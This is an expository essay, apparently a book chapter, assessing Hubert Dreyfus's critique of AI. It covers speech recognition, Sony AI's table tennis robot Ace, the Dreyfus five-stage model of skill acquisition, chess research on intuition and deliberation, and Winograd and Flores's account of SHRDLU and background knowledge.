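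Dreyfus's definition of the first function comes close to ruling out digital computers by itself. It excludes anticipating a set of determinate alternatives, or alternatives left completely open, and he says that a digital computer could offer nothing else. Papert had already attacked an earlier version of this step in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. His first example was an assembler, which translates a programmer's instructions into machine code. It often encounters an instruction to jump to a point in the program that it hasn't reached yet, so on a first pass it records where each point falls, and on a second it fills in the missing addresses. It therefore uses an incomplete picture of the whole to determine the parts. His second example, closer to perception, was a program by Adolfo Guzman that analysed drawings of solid objects. In these drawings, one edge often runs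 into another to make a T. A single T does not show which surface is in front, so the program combined many such junctions to work out what the objects were.

The assembler's blanks and Guzman's junctions are precisely defined from the start, as Dreyfus could point out, but a program can also hold many guesses at once, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. Whether this resembles a person's vague expectation of the back of a house matters to anyone describing experience, but it does not determine whether a program can recognize houses or transcribe speech, the example Dreyfus found most striking.

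### The mechanical secretary

In 1972 enthusiasts were predicting a machine that would type from dictation. Dreyfus replied that nobody knew how to begin making one and that further progress was unlikely. Listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on what they expect the speaker to mean, so a machine that tried to identify the sounds before the words would fail.

Dreyfus relied on Oettinger's account of the speech-recognition machines of the time. They measured several features of each sound and treated the measurements as the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions. Flat boundaries divided this space into blocks, one for each sound the machine could recognize. The method worked for about 20 to 100 sounds. Beyond that, the blocks became so small and crowded that the machine could not separate them reliably. Oettinger reluctantly suspected that listeners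 grasp the meaning first and pick out the sounds afterwards, if they do so at all. If that was right, he wrote, his colleagues' approach was doomed.

Papert was already more hopeful in 1968, when he remarked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that the idea of a robot taking dictation appals laymen because they have too romantic a picture of themselves and too simple a picture of computers. He was right about dictation. By 2025 automatic dictation was an ordinary feature of phones and office software. These programs can transcribe people whose voices they have never processed before, and they caption meetings and broadcasts live. Like human typists, they do worse when several people talk at once or when a name is unfamiliar.

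Dreyfus and Oettinger had nevertheless identified the real difficulty. "Recognize speech" said quickly sounds much like "wreck a nice beach". Today's systems are neural networks trained on huge collections of recorded speech, and they identify each stretch of sound by using what comes before and after it. Their last step still divides up a space of numbers, much as Oettinger described, but training determines which numbers the network computes, and those numbers reflect the whole phrase.

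A machine without a body can use the whole of an utterance to identify its parts, at least in transcription. Dreyfus expected otherwise because he thought a computer, "lacking a body, cannot respond as a whole". His defenders can reply that transcribing a sentence is not understanding it. Whether understanding language needs a body is a separate and harder question, but his forecast was about transcription. They can also reply that his target was the computer running hand-written rules, and that speech recognition succeeded only when engineers largely gave those up. That reply supports his claim about rules but gives up his claim about the body. The best reply is that the recordings come from people who have bodies, so the network draws on the skill of embodied speakers, much as Deep Blue drew on that of grandmasters. That is probably true, but it also means that a machine can have some of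 the benefits of a body without having one.

### Ping-pong

Playing table tennis requires a body, if only an arm. Dreyfus did not think a digitally controlled arm was very promising, because the computer would have to finish all its calculations before the ball arrived. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert had called it a routine technical question whether a given arm could intercept a ball in flight, and said that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had nothing to contribute to it.

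For about half a century, the evidence favoured Dreyfus. Robot table tennis contests began in 1983, but most of the robots that followed only sustained cooperative rallies, and none got beyond amateur level in competition before Sony AI built a robot called Ace.

Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes a robot arm guided by nine cameras around the court, which take 200 pictures a second to locate the ball in three dimensions. Three more sensors, which register only changes in brightness, measure the ball's spin. The arm has two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and the control program updates its commands a thousand times a second. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a delay of 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to acting, compared with roughly 230 for an elite human player.

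Sony's engineers trained a neural network, the *policy*, to play Ace's rally strokes instead of writing rules for them. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and the training process makes those that earn a high numerical reward more likely. The training took place in a simulator, starting from shots that people had played in recorded games. A second network, the *critic*, estimated how well the policy was doing. The critic received exact information about the simulated ball, while the policy had only the imperfect readings that real sensors would supply. Trained this way, the policy learned to combine its readings and anticipate the ball's path, although nobody had specified how. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had not believed it would work. The policy then controlled the real arm without further training on it.

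Ace played its first official matches in April 2025, and the results appeared in *Nature* a year later. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), it beat three of five elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. It lost to both professionals but took a game from one of them. Sony AI (2026) reported that Ace returned over 75 per cent of balls with spins of up to 450 radians (about 70 turns) per second. Top players can produce more than 160 turns per second. Ace also coped with balls that clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. In December 2025 it beat a professional for the first time.

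Sony's engineers then rebuilt parts of the arm, enlarged the networks and corrected the simulator. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results against eight more professionals between February and April 2026.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% three weeks later | No |
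| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

Ace beat seven of the eight at least once but never beat Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the group. It did much better against the women than against the men. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, since a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defence. All eight were meeting Ace for the first time, so none had had a chance to study it. (Shiomi, the only one to face it on two dates, did worse on the second.)

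### What Ace refutes

Ace refutes the practical forecast by showing that digital computers can finish the necessary calculations before the ball arrives, and do them well enough to beat most of the professionals Ace has played.

Ace's fast reactions make the game partly a different one, though. At 20 metres a second, a ball covers the length of a table in less than 140 milliseconds. A person who takes 230 milliseconds to react has to start moving based on what she expects, whereas Ace has time to watch the ball. In *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), John Billingsley, who helped start the robot contests in 1983, said that Sony's team had "used sledgehammer techniques", and much the same could be said of Deep Blue.

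But quick reactions were not enough against professionals. As the shots got faster and left Ace less time, Sony AI added a reward for anticipation. The reward was higher if the arm was in a position to move freely when it struck the ball, if more time had passed since the bounce, and if the arm's base had moved less during that time, so Ace did best by getting into place early and waiting. Hirano, who didn't know the formula, said that wherever she played the ball, the robot seemed to be there already. This at least resembles the body-set that Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty, and Ace needed it for a similar reason.

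### How far Ace supports Dreyfus

On one reading, Ace vindicates much of chapter 7. Dürr told O'Brien that nobody can program a robot by hand to play table tennis and that it has to learn from experience, which agrees closely with Dreyfus. Ace's training is also a recognizable form of "Do that again", with a reward in place of the satisfied need, and it supplies what Dreyfus's sketch lacked, a way of adapting a successful movement to a slightly different ball. On this reading, Dreyfus was right that explicit rules and calculated paths would not produce the skill, and wrong only in thinking that digital computers had nothing else to offer.

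The reading works only if we leave out much of the geometry Ace uses. Its cameras locate the ball by coordinates, in the "objective space" that Dreyfus said people can ignore. Ace learned its rally strokes without equations for swinging a racket, but it practised in a simulator built largely from physical models of the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, with machine learning to correct their errors. According to Circuit Digest's *AI Robot Outplays Elite Table Tennis Players With Its 20-ms Reaction Time*, a separate controller surrounds the learned policy and calculates how to avoid collisions.

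Ace could not learn from playing that the simulator it was trained in was wrong. The simulator applied too much air resistance to very fast shots, so smashes that landed on the simulated table flew too far in reality. Sony AI's engineers discovered this only when stronger opponents made the rallies faster. A human player whose smashes go long hits the next one differently, but Ace needed people to correct the physics and retrain its policy.

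Dreyfus's concession doesn't help him much either. Ace has motors, metal links and digital processors. If those count as sufficiently like our own components, his condition excludes almost nothing. If they don't, at least one demanding bodily skill doesn't require components like ours.

Ace has least of the third function, the transfer of skill between senses and limbs. Its policy controls eight particular joints and one racket. To let it serve from both sides of the court, Sony's engineers mirrored the serves themselves. Its cameras are not on its body, which is common in the field. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), the humanoids playing table tennis had no cameras of their own and relied on ten mounted around the table. Ace also plays a single game under fixed rules, which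 is much more uniform than the work of a factory or a workshop.

Engineers also chose what Ace should aim for. In a later chapter of his book, Dreyfus quotes the pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe, who wrote that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Dreyfus thought that even the word "values" made human concerns sound too much like entries in a table. He argued that people often learn what they needed only when they get it. Someone who falls in love, for example, discovers a need for that one person that was not there before, and everything else then looks different too.

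Nothing like this happens to Ace. Its policy developed a habit of hitting the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when stepping back would be better. Dürr called this "something that we don't particularly like" because it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. Dürr's team, not Ace, was dissatisfied with the habit, and it was up to the team to address it.

Having nothing at stake may not make Ace a worse player. Hirano said that she uses human opponents' feelings, pressing harder when she is ahead because she knows they are discouraged. She told Sony AI that when Ace makes a mistake, "it just resets", and she found that very difficult to play against.

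## How people become experts, and whether experts follow rules

Ace plays table tennis at a professional level without caring whether it wins. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that people cannot reach that level without caring whether they succeed, and that a learner who stays detached from her own mistakes stops improving about halfway to expertise. This was part of their theory of how people acquire skills, which they also used to criticize expert systems, the most commercially successful AI of the 1980s. An expert system is a program made of rules that its builders, called knowledge engineers, collect by interviewing specialists.

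Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) presented the first version of their theory in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, which the US Air Force funded. They rejected a view they associated with Piaget, that learners start with concrete cases and work up to abstract principles. They thought adults who learn from an instructor start with rules and end with a huge stock of remembered cases. Their evidence was mostly reports from skilled people: interviews with pilots, the ethnographer David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, and Adriaan de Groot's studies of how chess players see the board. They distrusted laboratory experiments because people behave differently in them. For example, judges in one experiment followed the published guidelines on bail and sentencing, but in court the same judges relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys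 and probation officers.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus did use one experiment, from 1972. Twenty-four people looked at four envelopes and had to say which ones they needed to turn over to check the rule that every sealed letter has a 5d stamp. The answer is the sealed envelope and the one with a 4d stamp, and 22 people got it right. Only seven did when the same problem used arbitrary symbols. Familiar things evidently make reasoning easier, but the experiment doesn't show how people become experts, because nobody in it was learning a skill.

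### Two lists of stages

The Dreyfus brothers derived their stages from four mental functions, each of which has a primitive and a sophisticated form. A learner comes to recall situations she has experienced as well as isolated features, to recognize wholes as well as parts, to decide by intuition instead of analysis, and finally to become absorbed in what she is doing instead of monitoring it. Four such changes could combine in sixteen ways, but the brothers held that each change requires the ones before it, which leaves five stages.

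In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they kept the number five but changed the list.

| Stage | 1980 report | *Mind over Machine* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice: applies rules to features anyone can recognize | Novice: the same |
| 2 | Competence: recognizes patterns learned from examples, and treats them all as equally important | Advanced beginner: much the same as competence in 1980 |
| 3 | Proficiency: sees whole situations in the light of a goal, but uses a principle to choose the action | Competence: notices too much, and copes by choosing a plan |
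| 4 | Expertise: the situation itself calls up the response | Proficiency: sees at once what the goal is, but works out how to reach it |
| 5 | Mastery: stops monitoring and has moments of complete absorption | Expertise: sees at once both the goal and how to reach it |

The 1986 model drops mastery and adds a new stage called competence, a name the 1980 model had used for a different stage. In the 1980 model, absorption came last, and skill made it possible. By 1986, emotional involvement began at the third stage, and the Dreyfus brothers thought nobody got beyond that stage without it.

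### One driver, five stages

Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarized the later version of the model with the example of someone learning to drive. As a novice, she notices only what anyone could recognize without experience, such as the number on the speedometer. Her instructor tells her to change into second gear at ten miles an hour, and she does. She may badly want to learn, but she doesn't feel responsible for the choice, because she can blame the rule if the car stalls on a hill.

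With practice she becomes an advanced beginner. She learns from examples to notice things that nobody can define for her, such as the sound of an engine racing or straining. She can then follow looser advice, such as shifting up when the engine sounds as if it is racing. She also learns to tell a drunk driver from an impatient one. She is still following instructions and is still detached.

Then there is too much to notice, and driving becomes exhausting. The competent driver copes by choosing a plan, which determines what she can ignore. When she leaves a motorway on a curve, she attends to her speed and forgets about the gears. She considers the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and decides that she is going too fast. She then has to choose whether to ease off the accelerator, release it or brake. She had no rule for choosing her plan, so she feels responsible for it. She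 is relieved if she gets round safely and shaken if she starts to skid.

A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain feels that she is going too fast without reasoning about it. Certain features of the situation stand out because she has been through many similar ones and cared how they ended. But she still has to think about whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. Stuart Dreyfus explains that there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of responding to it, so the responses take longer to learn.

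When a curve calls for braking, an expert driver takes her foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount, without comparing alternatives. She has learned to distinguish such curves from similar ones that don't need braking. Stuart Dreyfus describes her as fully involved. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) allow in *Mindless Machines* that an expert driver's mind "may be a hundred miles away" while her hands and feet make the decisions. Involvement therefore can't mean paying attention, and seems to mean responding to the road directly, without standing back from it.

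The brothers' most surprising claim is that a competent driver is less likely to become an expert if she analyses her mistakes. Suppose she overtakes dangerously, and only the other driver's quick reaction prevents a crash. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* that if she responds by adopting a stricter rule about overtaking, she will remain competent and timid. If she feels the fright fully but doesn't analyse what went wrong, she has a much better chance of becoming an expert. Stuart Dreyfus recommends replaying one's mistakes and letting them sink in. This is odd advice for chess players, who routinely analyse the games they lose to improve.

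The best evidence that learners need emotional involvement to become experts comes from the nursing researcher Patricia Benner. She found that student nurses who avoid it stop improving, and eventually burn out trying to keep track of all the rules. But these students may withdraw because they are already struggling.

Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and Intuition*, accept that Benner's interviews and observations give the theory some direct support, but they think the evidence for distinct stages is poor. People can be experts in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfus brothers admitted this, but Gobet and Chassy reply that the stages can then be taken only as suggestive. They add that in physics the progression seems to be reversed, because experts sort and solve problems by abstract principles while novices rely on concrete surface details. This seriously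 weakens the claim that skill in general moves from the abstract to the concrete, though it has less bearing on driving.

### What an interview recovers

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the development of expert systems, thought that experts build up rules of thumb and that a programmer only has to extract them. If experts couldn't state their rules, he thought practice had "compiled" them, as it does for someone who no longer thinks about the steps of tying a shoe. But Feigenbaum and his co-author Pamela McCorduck admitted that when they proposed a rule to an expert, the expert usually answered that it was true, but that anyone who saw enough patients or rocks would realize it wasn't true after all. They complained that "at this point, knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases."

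Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that an expert's knowledge does consist of ten thousand special cases. An expert who is asked for rules can only give the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program applies those rules faster and more accurately than a human beginner can, so it outperforms beginners and may be competent enough to be useful. The brothers concluded that it would never surpass the experts who supplied the rules.

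They supported this with the programs' records. Internist-I, a program for general medical diagnosis, received the test results of 19 patients, for whom pathologists had confirmed 43 diagnoses. It missed 18 of these, while clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed 15 and a committee of medical experts missed eight. Prospector, a geological program, had become famous for discovering a molybdenum deposit on a mountain in Washington State that its users had in fact told it about. It correctly mapped the parts that nobody had drilled, but these were too deep to be worth mining. Samuel's draughts program used rules of thumb from strong players and adjusted the weight of each by playing against itself. After 35 years, Samuel said that it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest.

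Chess seemed to fit the pattern too. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, by four games to none. Levy told a newspaper that a program's victory over a human world champion was "a lot further away than I thought", but it happened thirteen years later, in 1997.

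The Internist-I result is weaker support than it looks. The program did worse than the committee but found only three fewer diagnoses than the hospital's own clinicians, who were not beginners. MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for serious infections, did better still. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues at Stanford had eight specialists grade treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing which came from the program. The specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, and none of the five Stanford faculty members in the comparison scored above 62.5 per cent. The margin is tiny and the test was small, but the brothers said this kind of result would never happen. They accepted that MYCIN was impressive in its narrow area.

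The Dreyfus brothers' argument shows at most that interviews are a poor way to obtain expertise. It is not an argument against a machine that acquires its own special cases, and by 1992 the brothers were saying that their model had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning in a neural network.

### Simon's answer

According to Gobet and Chassy, Herbert Simon and the Dreyfus brothers agreed that expert intuition is fast and fluid, takes years of practice, and depends on perception. Simon, however, thought this intuition came from learning many small patterns, or *chunks*, each linked to an action. For example, a chess player who recognizes a certain arrangement of pawns around the enemy king immediately thinks of sacrificing a bishop. This link has the form of a rule, *if this pattern, then consider that move*, although the player may never have put it into words.

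So the dispute over whether experts follow rules depends largely on whether a vast number of learned links counts as a set of rules. The brothers gave two reasons for saying no. A chess position contains many chunks that suggest different moves, and Simon had not explained how the player chooses among them. And a chunk is the same whatever surrounds it, whereas they believed experts store a position as "an unanalyzable whole". Gobet and Chassy try to accommodate both sides in their own theory. Common chunks grow into larger frameworks, which they call *templates*, with slots that a player can fill in a fraction of a second, so the player rapidly builds up a sense of the whole from parts.

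Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested whether players grasp whole positions at a glance. They showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. The players rated each position on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and a chess program supplied the correct answers. Candidate masters were wrong by 1.58 steps on average and world-class players by 1.17. Someone who answered "equal" every time would have been wrong by 1.71, since each step had the same number of positions. Five-second intuition therefore improves with skill, but it is crude even in the best players.

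The players made bigger errors on crowded positions (1.50 steps) than on simpler ones (1.31). Chassy and colleagues took this as evidence that players assemble the whole from parts. They also counted it against the Dreyfus brothers' theory, which they thought predicted no difference. Both conclusions are premature, because crowded positions might also be harder to tell apart for someone who takes them in whole.

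### Kaplan's sums

The brothers ran a chess test of their own. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. While playing, Kaplan also had to add up numbers he heard at about one a second. Stuart Dreyfus reports that Kaplan, with his analytical mind fully occupied, "more than held his own" and produced fluid, coordinated play. He compares Kaplan to a politician who could do sums while greeting people in a receiving line, because a chess position is as familiar to a master as a face.

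Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers left out details needed to judge the test, including how much stronger Kaplan was, how he played without the sums, and whether the unusual conditions affected his opponent. The difference in strength matters a great deal because even a slightly stronger player should score more than half the points. Chess players have numerical *Elo ratings*, which predict results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points, which is 64 per cent for a lead of 100. The sums may therefore have weakened Kaplan's play without this showing in the result.

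Gobet and Chassy cite controlled experiments with more players, who had to find the best move in tactical positions while doing a second task. Preventing them from silently talking to themselves made no difference. Making them produce letters in random order, which uses up the attention needed for planning, made their choices much worse, and strong players suffered as much as weak ones. If strong players had replaced reasoning with intuition, they should have suffered less. Tactical positions may call for calculation more than others do, but Gobet and Chassy note that they come up in nearly every game between masters.

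### Less time and more time

If experts rely on intuition, hurrying them should do little harm. Early studies of chess seemed to confirm this. One found that masters played as well in fast games as in slow ones, but it involved only three masters, and its measure of quality couldn't distinguish them from much weaker players in the slow games. Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that Garry Kasparov's rating dropped from 2750 to 2646 when he played several strong opponents at once and had less time for each move. They thought the drop small, but by the Elo formula a player rated 2646 would score only about 35 per cent against one rated 2750.

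Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, had better data. In 1998 and 1999 the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands included both slow games, with about three minutes a move, and blitz games, with about 7.5 seconds. Twenty grandmasters played both, so Vidulich and Tsang could compare the same pairs of opponents at the two speeds. A chess program measured how many pawns' worth each move lost compared with the best one available. The average loss rose from 0.20 pawns a move in the slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. In blitz, they played about as badly as the losers of the slow games, whose average loss was 0.39.

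Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches. Moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slower ones, since champions know when they don't need to think. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* likewise reports that players are less likely to find the best move when they spend longer, presumably because they spend longer on harder positions. But errors in fast moves rose sharply just before move 40, when the players were running out of time.

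Extra time helps as well. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave chess players five minutes for each tactical problem and asked them to think aloud. Both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836) ended up choosing better moves than the first ones they mentioned. The stronger players kept their first choice 73 per cent of the time on easy problems, but only 22 per cent of the time on hard ones. Chassy and colleagues object that players usually study a position for a couple of minutes before mentioning any move, so the first move mentioned isn't pure intuition. If so, the study probably understates how much thinking helps.

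Some evidence from the strongest players supports the brothers. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players in three groups. More time improved the choices of the two weaker groups but made no difference to the strongest, whose average rating was 2506. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 lower-ranked players and found that the first move a player thought of was not reliably better than later ones. That fits the claim that intuition becomes trustworthy only with high skill. But each study used only four positions, and the strongest group in 2022 had about ten members, so the Wijk aan Zee games should count for more.

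Gobet wrote in 2018 that, according to the Dreyfus brothers, experts neither search nor think analytically. Stuart Dreyfus objected in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (Dreyfus and Rousse, 2018), which points out that *Mind over Machine* has a section on "deliberative rationality", the thinking experts do when they are unsure. The book's best-known sentence, that "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works", begins with the condition that things are proceeding normally. A master does calculate, but to reach future positions that she then judges intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus added that chess is a special case, because an imagined position is as complete and meaningful as the one on the board, while in most fields an imagined future is not.

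Gobet had misdescribed the theory, and the point about judging future positions is good. But Stuart Dreyfus also wrote in 1982 that strong masters still perform at expert level with ten seconds a move, and that this showed calculation was "not crucial to performance". That claim is very hard to maintain after Wijk aan Zee, at least for play between grandmasters.

### Thought in the middle of action

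The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, rejects the theory even for bodily skills, where it might seem to fit better than in chess. In *Thought in Action* (2016) she argues that experts often think about what they are doing, generally without harm. The strongest evidence against her comes from experiments like those of the psychologist Sian Beilock, in which experienced footballers dribbled worse when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Montero replies that no footballer normally attends to that, and that being distracted by an irrelevant detail of one's movements is different from thinking about how to play.

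Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016) argue in *Cognition in Skilled Action* that as a skill develops, the details of movement become largely automatic, which frees attention for the situation as a whole and for what to do next. The harder the conditions, the more attention the performer needs. On this account, the driver whose mind is a hundred miles away can manage because the road is easy. The Dreyfus brothers' condition that things are proceeding normally fits her case well, but it fits professional sport much less well because opponents try to disrupt normal play.

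Hubert Dreyfus's longest argument on this subject was with the philosopher John McDowell, who agreed with him that skilled people don't consult rules. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell had argued that human perception is conceptual throughout, meaning that a person can make a judgement about whatever she perceives. Otherwise, he thought, perception could never give her a reason to believe anything. Dreyfus replied in his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association that philosophers like McDowell described the upper floors of the building and ignored the ground floor. He called the ground floor *absorbed coping*, which is skilled action that responds directly to a situation, without deliberation. He held that adults share some of this with infants and animals, who have no concepts. In absorbed coping, a person acts on *solicitations*, the ways a situation draws her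 to respond.

McDowell answered that Dreyfus was wrong to assume that using concepts requires detachment. A person can use concepts while catching a ball, without stepping back to think about it. Dreyfus apologised for attributing to McDowell the view that reason consists of general rules, which McDowell had explicitly rejected. But he still denied that concepts are at work in absorbed coping, citing the New York Yankees second baseman Chuck Knoblauch. Knoblauch was an outstanding fielder until he began to think about the mechanics of his throw, and then his easy throws to first base went wild. He could still make the difficult ones, when he had no time to think. McDowell argued that Knoblauch's trouble began when his thinking became detached from his action, and that this doesn't show his earlier throws involved no thought.

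The example fits both accounts, so it can't settle the matter. McDowell's best evidence is that a skilled person can usually say what she was doing and why, even if the answer is only that the runner was fast. Dreyfus thought such answers were rationalizations after the event, which showed at most that an expert can remember the principles she followed when she was merely competent. He said the same about experts' answers to knowledge engineers. He may be right about some rapid actions. But a fielder who says the runner was fast is reporting something she saw at the time, not a principle from a manual, so McDowell's view is more convincing here. It doesn't help the knowledge engineers, though. Seeing that a runner is fast may involve a concept, but the fielder still has no rule to give an interviewer for how fast is too fast.

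## Winograd and Flores on language, background and breakdown

Knowledge engineers asked experts for the rules behind their judgements. Terry Winograd had already tried to write down the rules of ordinary English, which nearly all speakers follow but few can state. Between 1968 and 1970, as a doctoral student in Minsky's laboratory at MIT, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about toy blocks. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, Vendelø (2002) reports that Minsky had suggested children's stories as a subject because he thought they were simpler than adult ones, but Winograd was unsure. He chose blocks because others in the laboratory were building robots that moved real ones, although his own robot arm was only a picture on a screen.

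Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, prints a sample conversation in which the user first tells SHRDLU to pick up a big red block. A green block is on top of it, so the program finds a space for the green block and moves it first. Told to grasp "the pyramid", SHRDLU replies that it doesn't understand which pyramid the user means, since there are three. Soon afterwards it accepts the same phrase, because the conversation has by then mentioned a particular pyramid. The user can also teach it words, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and when he then orders a steeple, SHRDLU builds one. If he asks why it moved something, it gives its purpose, and if he keeps asking, it gives the purpose behind each purpose until it reaches "because you asked me to".

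SHRDLU combined a grammar of English, routines for interpreting words and phrases, and a reasoning program that drew conclusions and planned movements. Each part could use information from the others. For example, the order "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean moving a pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or putting the pyramid onto a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU checked the scene, found no blue pyramid on a block, and put the pyramid onto the block in the box.

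People work out what a pronoun refers to by drawing on everything they know. If someone says that Sam and Bill wanted to take the girls to the cinema but they had no money, listeners take "they" to be Sam and Bill, because the person who invites usually pays. Winograd thought it foolish, at that stage, to try to give a program all such knowledge, so he chose a world small enough to describe completely.

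The description was complete because Winograd had decided what there was to know. At one point the user says that the blue pyramid is his, and SHRDLU can later work out which things in the box he owns. But in the blocks world he can't sell the pyramid, lend it or have it stolen, so SHRDLU handles the word "own" without almost everything that makes ownership matter to people.

### Why Winograd gave up

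In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to the British Science Research Council. He was pessimistic about most of the field but counted Winograd's SHRDLU among the few hopeful signs. About a year later Winograd had stopped working on it. He was then at Stanford, trying to design a general language for representing knowledge with Daniel Bobrow of Xerox. Riegler, in *Konstruierte Illusionen*, explains why this sort of project fails. A programmer can divide each context into finer cases, but every case brings new ambiguities, and nobody can foresee them all. Winograd's textbook on language never got past its first volume, on syntax.

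One of Winograd's favourite examples was the word "bachelor". A program could store the definition "unmarried adult man", but people hesitate to call the Pope a bachelor, or a man who has lived for years with the mother of his child. They might well call a 17-year-old a bachelor if he runs his own business, but not if he lives with his parents. The answer also depends on whether someone is filling in a census form or looking for single men to invite to a party.

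Winograd credited conversations with Dreyfus for his "complete shift of research direction" away from AI. *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd*, in strategy+business, quotes the journalist John Markoff calling him "the first high-profile deserter from the world of AI". His co-author, Flores, had served in Allende's government, where he helped to set up a computer system for steering the Chilean economy in real time. After Pinochet's coup in 1973, Flores spent three years as a political prisoner, when, Riegler reports, he read Heidegger, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana and the American philosopher John Searle. He then took a doctorate at Berkeley, where the Dreyfus brothers and Searle were among his teachers. He had concluded that people use language to make commitments as well as to pass on information, and he and Winograd built their book around that idea.

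### The rationalistic tradition

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) criticize what they call the rationalistic tradition, a way of approaching problems that they find in science, management and everyday talk as well as in AI. Its three steps are to describe the situation as a set of objects with definite properties, find general rules that apply to such objects, and apply the rules to work out what to do. They accept that this works where the situation is well defined, but they argue that most situations are not, and that the tradition does not explain how anyone arrives at the description.

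Simon's example was a father whose car has a flat battery on the school run. Winograd and Flores use a woman whose old Chevrolet needs jump-starting and makes an ominous scraping noise when she brakes. A decision theorist would have her list the alternatives and compare them. But she could compare one new car with another, or a new car with a repair, with taking the bus, or with moving closer to work. Winograd and Flores think the hard part is explaining "how the alternatives relevant to a given context come into being". In their account, relevance comes from "a pre-orientation within a background", where the *background* is the shared, mostly unstated know-how and expectation against which anything makes sense.

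Winograd and Flores took their idea of background partly from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who defended prejudice in the literal sense of judging beforehand. Gadamer thought people need prejudices to experience anything as meaningful, and that nobody could get rid of them all and then look at the world afresh. Winograd and Flores conclude that people cannot make all their implicit beliefs explicit, because they always examine some of them from within the others. This is a good reason to think that nobody could state them all from a neutral standpoint. It doesn't show that any particular belief can't be stated, and a program might need only some of them.

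### Chairing a meeting

Heidegger's term *thrownness* is the condition of always finding oneself already in the middle of a situation. Winograd and Flores explain it by asking the reader to imagine chairing a meeting of about fifteen people who disagree strongly, say over whether their organisation should buy a new computer system. The chair has to decide whom to call on, when to cut someone off and when to take a vote. They make six observations about her position:

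- She cannot avoid acting, since if she does nothing the loudest people will take over.
- She cannot step back and reflect on each move, because the meeting carries on meanwhile.
- She cannot predict the effects of what she does.
- She has no stable picture of the situation. Patterns that seemed clear earlier may turn out to be wrong.
- Any description she gives of what is happening is an interpretation, and other people present could dispute it.
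- What she says is itself an action. If she announces that the group is close to agreement, she may bring the agreement about, or provoke someone into preventing it.

The example is persuasive as a description of chairing meetings, but it proves less about computers because several of the observations also apply to machines. Sony's table tennis robot can't avoid acting either, since letting the ball go past loses the point, and its engineers couldn't predict every effect of its shots. Only the last two observations concern language. The chair has no neutral account of the meeting to consult, and giving an account changes the meeting.

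### Fitting without a model

Winograd and Flores turn to Maturana to explain how anyone copes in such conditions without an accurate inner picture. Maturana had studied frogs' eyes, which contain nerve fibres that respond to small, dark, moving spots, and then colour vision. He concluded that events outside an organism trigger changes in its nervous system, but the structure of the nervous system determines what those changes are. The nervous system does not build up a copy of what is outside. Swarthmore College's *A More General Critique of AI* describes a demonstration that fits this view. If white light falls on a stick from one side and red light from the other, one of the stick's shadows looks green, although nobody has shone a green light on it.

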